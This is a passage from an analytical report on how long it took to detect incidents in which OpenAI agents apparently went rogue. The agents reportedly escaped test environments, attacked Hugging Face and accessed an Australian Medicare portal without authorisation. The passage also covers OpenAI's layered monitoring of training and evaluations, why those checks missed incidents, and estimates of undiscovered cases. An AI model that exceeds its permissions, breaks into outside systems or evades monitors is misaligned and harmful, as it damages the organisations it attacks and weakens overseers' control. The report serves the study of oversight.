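The dates for the Hugging Face attack come mainly from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, which puts the start of the main activity on 8 July. If the count starts then, OpenAI took 12 days to detect the attack. Hugging Face stopped the attack, and OpenAI's checks did not. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face did so two days after detecting it, without knowing who was responsible.

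According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission about a month before 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity by agents. The staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, and the attack peaked two weeks later. The checks had revealed part of the problem, as the tracking data did for Mars Climate Orbiter, but OpenAI's response was inadequate.

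The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on 19 July and concerned unusual account activity. Axios reports that agents also gained access to some of OpenAI's systems that day. The alert may have been a prompt response to this new activity, in which case the attack on Hugging Face may never have triggered an alarm at OpenAI.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government documents to reconstruct the dates of the incident, which involved the Medicare portal for statistics about Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI found the incident when it reviewed billions of past evaluation and training runs, after the checks at the time had missed it. The documents show that OpenAI knew by 12 August, so discovery took at most 54 days. At least 29 more days passed before OpenAI notified the agency that runs the portal.

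OpenAI then emailed the notice to a public inbox for security reports at 2:42 on a Thursday morning, but staff did not find it until a daily check at 14:12 on Friday, about 35 hours later. They confirmed the weakness the following Tuesday. The government's own systems had also failed to detect the access. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that an investigation would examine why.

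Some accounts date the access to 18 June because it happened early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still the 18th in much of the world. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* counts 84 days from 18 June to the notice. The count is 83 days if both dates are Australian.

Other cases give less exact evidence of long delays. In September, OpenAI published its first reports under a new disclosure framework, covering six incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It disclosed four more in October, including two it rated as critical but did not discover or disclose until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

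### Faster alarms and incidents nobody has found

OpenAI has expanded its monitoring to all training runs in which its most advanced models learn from rewards (reinforcement learning). It also monitors evaluations and its staff's use of its coding agent. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several layers of monitoring. The first checks for patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then examine its reasoning and actions, and agents can investigate the full record before deciding whether a person should step in.

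In the September incident in the table, this system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. When OpenAI replayed its records of the Hugging Face attack through the new system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

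The September result is better evidence than the replay, because the system's designers already knew about the Hugging Face attack. But it is only one incident. A system that raised thousands of false alarms could achieve the same times, and people might then respond more slowly.

Recent incidents can also make detection look faster than it is. Suppose several incidents occur on 1 September, with detection lags spread evenly between zero and 90 days. By 1 October, only a third of them will have been detected, with an average lag of 15 days. The true average is 45 days, but it won't be known until the end of November. The short lags seen so far for September therefore do not show that OpenAI found every incident that month quickly.

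The evidence also comes largely from the companies that build the agents. Anthropic's usage data cover only its own models, and Claude did most of the classification. OpenAI's incident reports include only events that the company found and chose to disclose. Jose and Thomas note that Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, but a company may report more incidents because it looks harder for them. We cannot calculate failure rates from these reports without knowing how many runs each company examined.

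Outside investigators can find events that a company has not reported. According to Diario TI, the research group Transluce found three more episodes from May and June in which agents had probed websites for weaknesses. Transluce saw no evidence that any attempt had succeeded, and it directly linked only two of the episodes to agents it attributed to OpenAI.

Comparing two separate searches can also give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose a company finds 20 incidents and an outside group finds 10, of which 5 are also on the company's list. The company has then found half of the outside group's incidents. If it has also found half of all incidents, there are about 40 in total, and 15 are on neither list. This works only if the searches are independent. If both rely on the same incomplete records, they will tend to turn up the same incidents, and the estimate will be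 too low.
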